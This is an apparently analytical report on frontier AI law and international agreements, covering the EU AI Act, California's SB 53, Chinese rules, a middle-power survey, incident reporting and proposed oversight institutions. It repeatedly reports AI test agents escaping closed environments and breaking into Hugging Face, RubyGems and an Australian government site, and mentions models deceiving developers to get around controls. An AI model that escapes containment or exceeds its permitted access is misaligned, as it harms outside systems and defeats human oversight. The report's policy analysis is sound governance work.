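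On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. A spokesperson would say only that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

### American state laws and federal promises

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and to follow it. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents. They must not punish employees who report dangers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is less than half a percent of the $225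 million training cost estimated earlier.

The law requires developers to cover certain subjects in the framework but lets them set the standards. California can punish a company that breaks its own plan, but it can do little about one that sets lenient limits and stays within them.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. It also creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

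Federal policy relies on cooperation. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, invites developers to give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before release. In October, the White House and several leading companies published a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, describes it as a voluntary document that points towards self-regulation. Londono considers it a positive step in many ways but says it leaves other questions open. Promises like these can have some legal effect, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that mislead consumers, but not on developers that don't make them.

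In December 2025 Trump also ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told officials to use federal broadband money to pressure states. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so SB 53 stands unless Congress displaces it or a court strikes it down. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. If Congress replaced the state laws with only the voluntary arrangements, the United States would lose most of its binding duties aimed at frontier models.

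### China's rules for public services

China's main binding rules are its Interim Measures on generative AI services, in force since August 2023. They apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion, the company must complete a security assessment and register with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration. Inspectors can demand explanations of training data and algorithms, and can have a service suspended. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

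China is unusual in setting numerical pass marks. Under a 2024 technical document on these assessments, companies must put at least 1,000 test questions to a model, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions on a forbidden list and no more than 5% of those on a permitted list. The tests mostly concern political content, discrimination, privacy and accuracy, so a model that was very good at breaking into computer networks could pass them.

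The Chinese authorities address more extreme dangers mainly through guidance. On 14 September 2026 they released version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework. *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that the new version updates the classification of AI risks and recommends technical and administrative measures. Earlier versions already listed loss of control and help with weapons among the risks. The framework doesn't create a legal duty to test for either danger, but it may influence later standards, and a Chinese company would be unwise to ignore it.

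### What twenty middle powers have enacted

The survey of AI middle powers gives the best available picture of the law outside the United States and China. Conducted in June and July 2026, it covers the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions, from Japan and Britain to Kenya and Peru. The survey is based on a full reading of 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and draft bills, which were split into separate provisions and searched for rules on large-scale risk assessment, model testing, prohibitions and their enforcement, and serious incident reporting. It also records where a full search found nothing, and outside experts checked the results for each jurisdiction.

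Sixteen of the twenty address at least three of the four subjects, but only 22% of the provisions are in binding law. The researchers also conclude that no jurisdiction outside the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models.

The survey's detailed results don't fully match its headline finding. Of 136 provisions on testing, six are binding, and the survey counts two of those as applying to developers, one in the AI Act and the other in Article 30 of South Korea's AI law. The Korean article mostly directs companies to try to have high-impact AI certified before they supply it, which may be why the headline finding leaves it out. A more cautious finding would be that only the EU clearly has such a duty.

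The 22% figure depends on how the researchers counted. They generally treated each section of a document as one record, so a government with five sections of binding law and twenty sections of guidance would score 20%, even if the law mattered far more than the guidance. Their categories also come partly from the AI Act, which favors the EU. They acknowledge this, and say their counts show where texts are dense rather than how strong the duties are.

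The survey records what legal texts require rather than what happens in practice. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". A regulator can also have strong powers on paper but too few staff to use them. The survey excludes defence and companies' voluntary commitments, and its twenty jurisdictions are not a random sample. It is good evidence that most of these governments could not take a developer to court over an untested model, but weaker evidence of how much pressure developers feel.

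### Does anyone have both the duty and the power?

A rule on developers works only if it requires someone to act and someone else can enforce it. The table shows how far the three largest regimes meet these two conditions at each stage of a model's life cycle.

| Stage | EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and internal use | Duty in dispute, strong powers | Clear duty in California, weak powers | No duty under the 2023 measures |
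| Testing | Duty and powers | Self-written plans in California, voluntary federal tests | Duty and powers, mainly over content |
| Release | No approval needed, but the AI Office can act afterwards | Publication duty in California, export controls in an emergency | Registration before public launch |
| Incident reporting | Duty and fines | Duty and small fines in California | Some duties |
| Liability | Strict, but only towards individuals | Ordinary lawsuits | Ordinary lawsuits |

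### Training and internal use

The summer's break-ins happened during tests, and OpenAI mainly blamed a model it used only for internal research. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applied to that model.

Several passages suggest it did not. The definition of a general-purpose model contains an exception for research, and Article 2(8) (reproduced by DATUREX) also excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Recital 25 (on artificialintelligenceact.eu) applies the same exclusion to "product-oriented research", so a company keeps the exemption even if it hopes to sell the result. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment a product goes on the market, and that there is no clear consensus about models still in testing.

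The Commission says the duties cover a model's "entire lifecycle", starting with its large pre-training run. Article 55 supports this because the risks it covers include those that come from development. Requiring a developer to manage those risks would make little sense if everything it did before release were exempt.

Pistillo, who works at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests frontier models, distinguishes between models that are eventually sold and those that never leave the company, which the debate often confuses. A developer that sells a model can have duties covering the period before the sale. A model that is only used internally is harder to fit into the Act. Pistillo's main argument for including it is that a company can put an AI system into service by supplying it for its "own use in the Union". On this reading, the Act applies once staff begin to use the system for their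 work, but not to earlier tests or to systems whose sole purpose is scientific research. OpenAI could reply that the passage concerns finished systems, not models, and that the staff using the system work in San Francisco, outside the Union.

Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model can also count as being on the market if the company uses it internally for something essential to a product it supplies to others, or in a way that affects people's rights in the EU. A model that writes much of the code for the next version of ChatGPT might meet the first condition. The Commission's interpretation would cover many of the models that matter most, but it doesn't bind the courts.

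Finally, Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions. The Commission could argue that OpenAI's test became real-world testing when it accidentally reached Hugging Face's servers. But the Act uses the term for trials that a company deliberately runs outside the laboratory to gather data. That description fits poorly here, because OpenAI thought its agents were in a closed environment.

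The Commission's case is fairly strong for models that a developer later sells, and stronger for tests of models already on sale, because the exclusion covers only what happens before a model goes on sale. Its case is weakest for research models that a company never releases, which may be the most capable models. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the planned investigations told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Deciding such a case would probably require settling how far the exclusion goes.

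California's SB 53 avoids most of this argument because it expressly requires large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from their own use of their models. They must also send summaries of these assessments to the state, normally every three months. But the law doesn't give the state power to halt a training run or demand access to a model. China's 2023 measures exempt companies that develop generative AI without offering it to the public.

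### Testing

Even in the EU, developers mostly test their own models. Article 55 requires them to follow the state of the art but not to use an outside tester. The middle-power survey found the same pattern elsewhere. Of the 136 testing provisions it covered, 90 provide for self-assessment, while 30 allow for an independent third party.

Few of the texts define what counts as passing a test. Most name a type of test, such as safety testing, and give no benchmark or failing score, so a developer could comply by running a test that every model passes. Only two provisions, one in the EU's code and one in Britain, mention measuring how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. This is the test that would show whether a chatbot makes a biological weapon easier to build.

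Britain's AI Security Institute has much more experience of testing frontier models than the AI Office, but it has no statutory powers and depends on companies to submit them. Independent testers such as METR and Apollo Research also lack such powers and depend on companies' cooperation. They complain that access is inconsistent and that they get days, not weeks, to finish their work. The easiest improvement for the EU might be to let such testers work under the AI Office's powers, since Article 92 already allows it to appoint independent experts.

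### Release

A developer doesn't need the Commission's approval to release a model in the EU. It decides for itself whether the risks are acceptable, and the AI Office can intervene afterwards. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the Act, told Soares that the office has the legal powers it needs but lacks political backing, resources and expertise.

Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, doubts that powers over the market would prevent another escape, because a developer can say it has fixed the problem, or has shut one model down and moved to another. He would check whether companies keep the promises they made in the code of practice. He also suggests that regulators could require a developer to restrict a model's internet access until it solves a safety problem. Such a restriction would have been directly relevant to the summer's incidents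 and far less drastic than a recall.

Before the June export order, the US government had given developers no general rule about which tests a model must pass, so they could not predict what would lead to such an order. China requires registration and can refuse it, but it does so mostly to control the content of public AI services.

Laws could also regulate release by banning certain capabilities outright, since a tester could check for them beforehand. The middle-power survey found 127 prohibitions, of which 90 concern a use, 24 a capability and 13 a harmful outcome. Only one concerns help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none concerns a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. More than half don't specify who would detect a breach.

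### Incident reporting

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that only China and the EU had made incident reporting compulsory for general-purpose AI by July 2025. California has since done the same.

Under the AI Act, a developer must tell the AI Office about a serious incident "without undue delay". The Act sets no deadline in days, which makes it hard to prove that a report was late. Companies that signed the code have two to fifteen days to report, depending on the harm. The Commission has published a reporting form and says that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

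OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in but did not report a May incident in which its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software to programmers. Soares writes that the Commission has acknowledged that the Act required a report. The duty already applied in May, but the AI Office could not yet fine anyone for ignoring it.

Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be. One likely problem is that the Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. A developer that catches an escaped agent just before it does damage may not have to report the case, even though regulators might learn a great deal from it.

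California's definition is narrower. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A developer must also report a model that deceives the developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI might therefore have had no duty to report the Hugging Face break-in to California, its home state.

Small incidents can also add up without reaching a threshold. SB 53's threshold of $1 billion in damage applies to a single incident. Suppose the same fault causes 200 separate incidents, each costing $10 million:

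200 × $10 million = $2 billion

The middle-power survey cites a comparison of the Californian and European rules, which found that neither has a way to combine related incidents that individually fall below the reporting threshold, or requires near misses to be reported.

The survey found no binding rule in force outside the EU that requires developers to report serious AI incidents. Several countries rely on older rules about data breaches, cyberattacks or financial crime, which cover an AI incident only if it also counts as one of these. The agent that entered the Australian health statistics site reached no personal information, so a rule on leaked personal data would probably not have applied, and Australia's AI reporting provisions are only guidance. OpenAI therefore probably broke no AI reporting law by taking 84 days to tell the government. Even the EU rule requires developers to inform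 only regulators, not the victim.

### Liability

An EU directive makes manufacturers liable for defective products, including software and AI, even if they were not careless. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, according to DLA Piper. Only individuals can claim, and only for certain kinds of damage, so the directive would not help a company in Hugging Face's position. Gori notes that a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against the manufacturer's will. A court would then have to decide whether it is enough that the developer did not want the escape, or whether to examine what the developer did to prevent it.

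The Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have harmonised national rules on who has to prove what. It formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025, partly because national liability laws differed so much.

Criminal law is a poor substitute because hacking offences usually require intent, and a developer can say that nobody told the agent to break in. SB 53 leaves enforcement to California's attorney general, so victims cannot sue under it, but they can still sue for negligence if they can show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. The frameworks that SB 53 requires developers to publish may help, because victims can compare what the developer promised with what it did.

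## What do existing international agreements cover, and what do they miss?

No international agreement required OpenAI to tell Australia about the agent in the country's health statistics site. Governments have signed many agreements on AI since 2023, but those on frontier models are only promises, and the main AI treaty does not distinguish between a frontier model and a hiring classifier.

| Instrument | Subject | Binding? | Who has joined | Who checks |
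|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | AI in general | Yes, on states that ratify | Signatories include the EU, Britain and the US | National overseers; states report to one another |
| G7 Hiroshima Process (2023) | Advanced AI | No | G7 governments; about 20 companies in the first reporting round | The OECD publishes companies' own reports |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | Frontier models | No | 20 companies, a few of them Chinese | No official body |
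| Network of state testers (2024) | Advanced models | No | Ten founding members, including the US but not China | Members compare test methods |
| UN Panel and Dialogue (2025) | AI in general, except military uses | No | All 193 UN members | Nobody |
| Call for Control (September 2026) | Frontier models | No | Leaders from 20 countries at launch, and the European Commission's president | Nobody |
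| US-China dialogue and channel (September 2026) | AI risks and incidents | No | The US and China | Nobody |
| Paris Declaration (November 2026) | Frontier models | No | Nine governments and nine companies | Nobody so far |
| Pax Silica (2025) | Supply chains for chips, AI and minerals | No | 24 signatories, led by the US | Nobody |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (2026) | Cooperation on AI | Founding agreement only | 29 countries, led by China | Nobody |

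### A human rights treaty

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. States that ratify it, but not those that only sign it, must assess the risks AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, give people a way to complain, and set up some form of domestic oversight.

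A government has to apply the convention's principles to its own use of AI, but it may choose other measures for private companies, which gives it wide discretion. The convention also exempts research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with people's rights. A test that breaks into a stranger's server might meet that condition, so the convention is arguably clearer than the AI Act on this point. But the convention's duties fall on states, so developers have no obligations under it until a state passes a law.

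The United States signed the convention under President Biden. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* lists the convention among several steps by which the country accepted a role for international institutions, an approach the second Trump administration seems to have dropped. China took no part in drafting the convention.

### What companies promised in 2023 and 2024

In October 2023 the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, agreed on a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The code came out of talks that began at the group's Hiroshima summit. Its eleven points include testing models, publishing their limitations and sharing information about incidents. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, launched a questionnaire in which companies explain how they follow the code. About twenty answered in the first round.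 The common questions make companies easier to compare, but each company writes its own answers and nobody checks them against the company's internal records.

An updated questionnaire appeared in May 2026. Leaders met at Évian the following month and had lunch with executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies. They adopted nine declarations, but *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leaders' texts did not mention the Hiroshima Process.

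In May 2024, sixteen companies made a stricter promise by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and four more joined later. The signatories include Z.ai (then called Zhipu) and MiniMax as well as OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. Each promised to publish a framework by the next summit, in February 2025, explaining what level of risk it would consider intolerable and how it would stay below that level. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not do so. This is probably still the most demanding commitment that both American and Chinese developers have signed, although each company decides for itself what is intolerable.

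### Have developers kept these promises?

By March 2025, a month after the deadline, the testing organisation METR had counted published frameworks from twelve of the twenty companies that had signed. Z.ai and MiniMax were not on its list.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored sixteen companies' public disclosures against an older set of promises. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights from theft was only 17%. A low score on this measure could mean that a company was careless or that it kept quiet about its security, which is sometimes sensible, so the study is better evidence of how little outsiders can see than of how many promises companies broke.

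Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its safety documentation some weeks later. That August, sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments with this delay. Google said it was keeping the commitments. The parliamentarians had nobody to appeal to, and they had no clear rule to cite because the Seoul text sets no deadline for publishing results after a release.

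Companies can also rewrite their frameworks. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that lets it relax some safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk model without similar ones. OpenAI is being honest about the race between developers, but the clause makes the company's promise depend partly on what the least careful frontier developer does.

The summer of 2026 was a harder test of the Hiroshima code, which asks developers only to "work towards" sharing information about incidents. Even OpenAI's 84-day delay in telling Australia is therefore difficult to call a breach. On this evidence, developers have been better at publishing documents than at doing anything that slows them down, though documents are also the easiest thing for outsiders to check.

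### The network of state testers

Ten governments, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore, Kenya and the EU, founded a network of AI safety institutes in 2024. In the network's first joint exercise, experts tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and found that small differences in method could change the results. Two governments could therefore test the same model in good faith and reach different conclusions. Governments need to agree on methods before they can rely on each other's tests.

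The network has since dropped "safety" from its name and become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It cannot require anyone to provide a model. Its American member, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, gets access through agreements with individual companies, reached with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Trump's June executive order then gave the lead on access before release to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency. Tanner and colleagues write that it is unclear whether this access will feed into the centre's evaluations. If it doesn't, the centre, which compares methods with other governments, may not be the first American body to see new models.

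China is outside the network. In July 2026 a Chinese government research academy launched its own initiative on evaluating foundation models and invited organisations worldwide to pool their tests.

### The UN's panel and dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies by consensus. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives every member state a place to discuss it. Neither body deals with military AI or can make rules.

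The Panel has 40 members and a three-year mandate, and is co-chaired by Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. Its first report, in July 2026, found that the length of software task that AI agents can handle was doubling roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lagged behind. The report also warned that by the time evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act. But the co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the Panel's work. This seems a reasonable way to keep both the US and Chinese governments reading its reports, but it leaves policy conclusions to the Dialogue.

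The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. In the more than 1,500 written submissions received beforehand, governments ranked building their own capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Some people at a later Brookings discussion saw the meeting as the first real chance for poorer countries to shape AI governance, and others found it abstract. The Dialogue's current mandate includes only one more session, in New York in May 2027, so the Panel could still be publishing reports after the Dialogue has stopped meeting.

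The United States was the only country to oppose the Dialogue at its launch, and it sent a working-level official to Geneva. CSIS concluded in 2025 that American opposition substantially reduced the Dialogue's near-term relevance. The Panel may matter more, since a government can use its findings without anyone else's consent.

### The Call for Control, September 2026

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched a statement on 21 September, two days before the Security Council met. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) gives the text and lists the first 22 signatories, who came from 20 countries and the European Commission and included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. The version the Dutch government released the next day listed 21 countries,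 according to *Dutch government publishes call from 21 countries and the EU* (Stanciuc, 2026). The statement stayed open for others to join.

The leaders want companies to adopt "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation" and give evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, make verification possible and call states together when models cross capability thresholds.

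The Call oddly asks companies for mandatory testing, which only a government can impose. Most of the signatories could pass such a law at home, but the survey of middle powers found no jurisdiction outside the EU that had clearly done so. A Kenyan or Icelandic testing law would have little effect on a developer in California, which probably explains why the leaders addressed the companies and the UN instead. But Germany and Spain already belong to a union with binding rules, and they could considerably advance the Call's aims by giving the AI Office more staff.

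The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were missing from the September list. American and Chinese signatures would have changed the most, since those two countries host nearly all the frontier developers.

### An incident line between Washington and Beijing

The two host states were meanwhile making their own arrangement. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. In *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, Sedensky (2026) reports that Bessent then announced an American proposal for a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. China's commerce ministry called the AI discussions in that round of trade talks the two countries' first dialogue on the subject.

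After Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington ended on 25 September, both governments announced a channel for AI incidents and a further dialogue in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The White House calls the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue, because Trump dislikes the term AI, while the Chinese government calls it the AI Dialogue (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026)).

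A working channel could be very useful. If an American test agent escaped and got into a Chinese power company's network, Chinese officials would be less likely to treat the intrusion as an attack if Washington warned Beijing within hours that nobody had ordered it. But as of 17 November, neither government had said publicly what counts as an incident, who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Without an agreed definition, American officials might spend the first day deciding whether the intrusion was an incident they should report.

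Bessent expected the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen to advance the November dialogue, with an exchange of methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met there on 19 November, but accounts of the meeting mention no separate session of the dialogue, so whether it took place depends on whether their discussion counts. China's account describes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reports an agreement on guardrails but doesn't explain what they are.

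Bessent named one result, an agreement between the presidents that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without a human (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This could matter a great deal in a crisis, but it covers how armies use AI and doesn't affect how OpenAI or DeepSeek tests a model. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

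### What the Paris signatories promised

The Paris Declaration of 9 November is more detailed than the Call. The French presidency published the text as *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026). The signatories were the governments of Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone, and the companies Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Synthesia.

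| Who | Promise | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | Offer safe channels for whistleblowers | Concerns about "systemic risks" on reasonable grounds |
| Governments | Clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including across borders | They only "recognize the need" |
| Developers | Disclose what their models can do and the known risks | No deadline |
| Developers | Support independent evaluation | "Where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
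| Developers | Be able to shut models down, including during training and internal use | Only operations within their control |
| Both | Build a common framework for evaluation | No deadline |
| Both | Publish evaluation findings in a standard format | Only non-sensitive findings |
| Both | Share information and give early warning of serious incidents | No deadline, and no agreed definition yet |

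The promise about training and internal use is an advance, at least on paper, because two of the leading developers accept that they should be able to stop a model that never leaves the company. Lawyers still disagree about how far the AI Act covers such models. The signatories also want to share "precursor signals" of serious harm, which could include an escaped agent that staff catch before it does any damage. European and Californian reporting rules probably wouldn't cover many such cases.

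A commitment to independent evaluation is much weaker if the developer decides when evaluation is appropriate. The signatories also promise to comply strictly with safety standards that competent national authorities set or recognise. For Mistral this means European law, and for OpenAI and Anthropic in the United States it means mainly state law, since the federal government has no binding safety standard for frontier models. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the text lacks teeth.

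Google, Meta and SpaceXAI did not sign. On Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic had 2.93 million H100-equivalents of computing capacity and the five largest American-owned developers had 6.13 million between them:

2.93 million ÷ 6.13 million ≈ 48%

So the three that stayed out had slightly more than half of the five companies' capacity. Still, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed a text that their own government did not sign, so a government's refusal does not necessarily keep its companies out of an agreement. Germany, Spain, Singapore and Australia supported the Call in September but are not on the Paris list.

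### Two rival groupings

Each host state also leads its own grouping. The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supplies of semiconductors, AI and rare earths. Ten more partners joined in June 2026, including the EU, Germany, the Netherlands and Kazakhstan, bringing the total to 24. At the same summit, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement supporting the use of AI for economic growth.

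As part of Pax Silica, the State Department is offering funding for a system that records where chips and minerals come from, so that they can pass through customs faster. It will start in Panama's ports. Its purpose is trade, but the records would also be useful to anyone who later wanted to count advanced chips.

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement at a conference in Shanghai a year later, and the organisation will probably have its headquarters there. Chinese officials describe it as a place for countries to cooperate on innovation. At the same conference, China's planning agency published an action plan for AI cooperation that covers eight areas, one of which is security.

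According to Tanner and colleagues, neither grouping places any duty on frontier developers or gives members a say in how developers test models. They offer supplies, partners and technology, which is what many governments want most. Membership doesn't seem to prevent a country from also asking for stricter oversight, since leaders from Germany, the Netherlands and Kazakhstan, which all belong to Pax Silica, signed the Call for Control. But a country that depends on American chips may be careful about how hard it pushes for that oversight.

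### If an agent broke into the same website again

Suppose another OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website in December 2026. Australia's prime minister signed the Call, whose supporters want governments to share reports of serious incidents, but the United States did not. OpenAI signed the Paris Declaration, but Australia did not. The new channel between the United States and China would not help Australia. The Paris Declaration sets no deadlines, so another 84-day delay would not miss one, though it would be hard to reconcile with what OpenAI promised there.

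Australian officials would also struggle to show that the case met any agreed definition of an "incident". European and Californian law define incidents differently, and the United States and China have published no definition for their channel. The Paris signatories say they want to align their classifications, which suggests they have not yet done so.

Australia also could not send anyone to look at the developer's records, because no existing agreement gives an outside body the right to enter a company, question its staff or examine a model. The AI Office has some of these powers, but they come from EU law and protect people in the EU, so Australia would again depend on a briefing from OpenAI.

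The lack of duties in some agreements is closely connected to the absence of host states from others. The United States and China both accepted the 2023 Bletchley Declaration and the UN's two bodies, which require little of them. Neither signed the Call or the Paris Declaration. So far, governments have secured both countries' participation only by asking for less.

### Can a promise harden into law?

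Supporters of non-binding agreements can point to the Seoul commitments of May 2024, in which companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. By January 2026, California required large frontier developers to publish and follow such a framework, and signatories of the EU's code of practice had accepted similar duties. It is hard to prove that the Seoul commitments caused either development. But many of the largest companies already had such frameworks, so they could not easily tell legislators that the requirement was impossible to meet.

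Non-binding agreements are also quick to adopt. Nine heads of government and nine chief executives could sign the Paris Declaration in a day, whereas a treaty takes years to negotiate and ratify, and frontier models change every few months. A common test method or incident form can start as a voluntary practice, where failure does little harm, and improve before anyone writes it into law.

A government or company can also cite a voluntary promise as a reason not to legislate, and promises can fade, as the Hiroshima Process seems to have done among G7 leaders. Turning a promise into law also requires a legislature with authority over the developer. For most frontier models that means California, Congress or Beijing, and the Trump administration is trying to weaken California's power to make such laws.

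Nuclear safety gives some grounds for hope. In 1985 the International Atomic Energy Agency issued voluntary guidelines on telling neighbouring countries about radioactive releases. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and by September states had turned much of that guidance into a binding convention on early notification, which the Soviet Union signed. The drafters could work so fast because the guidelines already existed. But it took a disaster to persuade governments, and the Soviet Union could not conceal it because monitors at a Swedish power station picked up the radiation within two days. Australia, by contrast, learned about the agent from an email.

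## What international arrangements have been proposed, and could compliance be checked?

Since 2023, researchers have been designing international bodies that could oversee frontier developers. Company heads and lawyers added proposals in 2026. The designs differ most in what would happen to a country that refused to cooperate. Under some, the only consequence would be a published report, while under others the country would lose its supply of chips.

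### Four kinds of institution

Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, grouped the jobs an international body might do into four possible institutions.

| Institution | Main work | Precedent | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Establish what experts agree on about risks and benefits | The UN's climate panel, the IPCC | Little research to assess, and political pressure |
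| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set safety standards, help states apply them, perhaps monitor compliance | The UN's aviation and nuclear agencies | Persuading states to join, and keeping standards current |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Give poorer countries access to advanced models | Gavi, the vaccine alliance | People can misuse the same models, and many countries lack computers and training |
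| AI Safety Project | Pool researchers, computers and models for safety research | CERN, the physics laboratory | Getting access to developers' models without draining their safety teams |

The UN's scientific panel now does much of the proposed commission's job, and the network of state testers does a small part of the standard-setter's. Nothing like the collaborative exists yet. Ho and colleagues suggested, more tentatively, that access to models could also be a reward for accepting oversight. But a country that receives a model's weights keeps them even if it later expels the inspectors. Online access is a less valuable reward because a country can lose it in an evening, as Anthropic's customers did in June.

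### What happens to a country that fails certification

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify countries rather than companies. National regulators would still license and inspect developers, and the IAIO would check that the regulators do this properly. Aviation works similarly. One advantage is that a government would not have to let foreign inspectors into its laboratories, where they might learn secrets.

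Norvia, an invented country, hosts one frontier developer. Its law requires safety tests before release, but the regulator has three staff and has never read a test report. IAIO assessors discover this, and the organisation's board votes to withdraw Norvia's certificate. The board would include technical experts, civil society groups, and countries with and without frontier developers.

The IAIO has no customs officers, so the penalties come from the other members' own laws. They stop importing goods whose supply chains include Norvian AI. They may also stop exporting advanced chips to Norvia, so its developer can keep using the chips it has but cannot add to them. Suppose the developer earns €5 billion a year after running costs, €4 billion of it in certified countries, and proper regulation would cost it €200 million a year. It would soon be asking its own government to hire inspectors.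 In fact, the certified countries would need to account for only 4% of its earnings to make compliance worthwhile:

€200 million ÷ €5 billion = 4%

A member might still be tempted to keep buying a cheap Norvian model and let other members impose the sanctions. Trager and colleagues therefore suggest making enforcement a condition of certification, so that a member that keeps trading with Norvia risks losing its own certificate. States that wanted to avoid imposing the penalties would then have to join together to oppose them.

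The plan has some practical gaps. A car part designed with a Norvian model looks like any other, and open-weight models don't pass through customs. The penalty's force also depends on how much each side needs the other. In May 2021 American regulators downgraded Mexico's aviation safety rating, which stopped Mexican airlines from adding flights to the United States. Mexico changed its aviation law and regained the rating in September 2023. If the United States failed certification, the members would have to give up most of the leading models and much of their office software, so the board would probably renew the certificate anyway.

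### An inspectorate, a chip treaty and a limit on training

Nuclear institutions are the other main source of ideas. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes combining national rules based on training compute with an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. A Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), would bar countries without certified rules from importing the best chips. The agency would grow out of the network of state testers, first running tests and later carrying out trial inspections of data centres.

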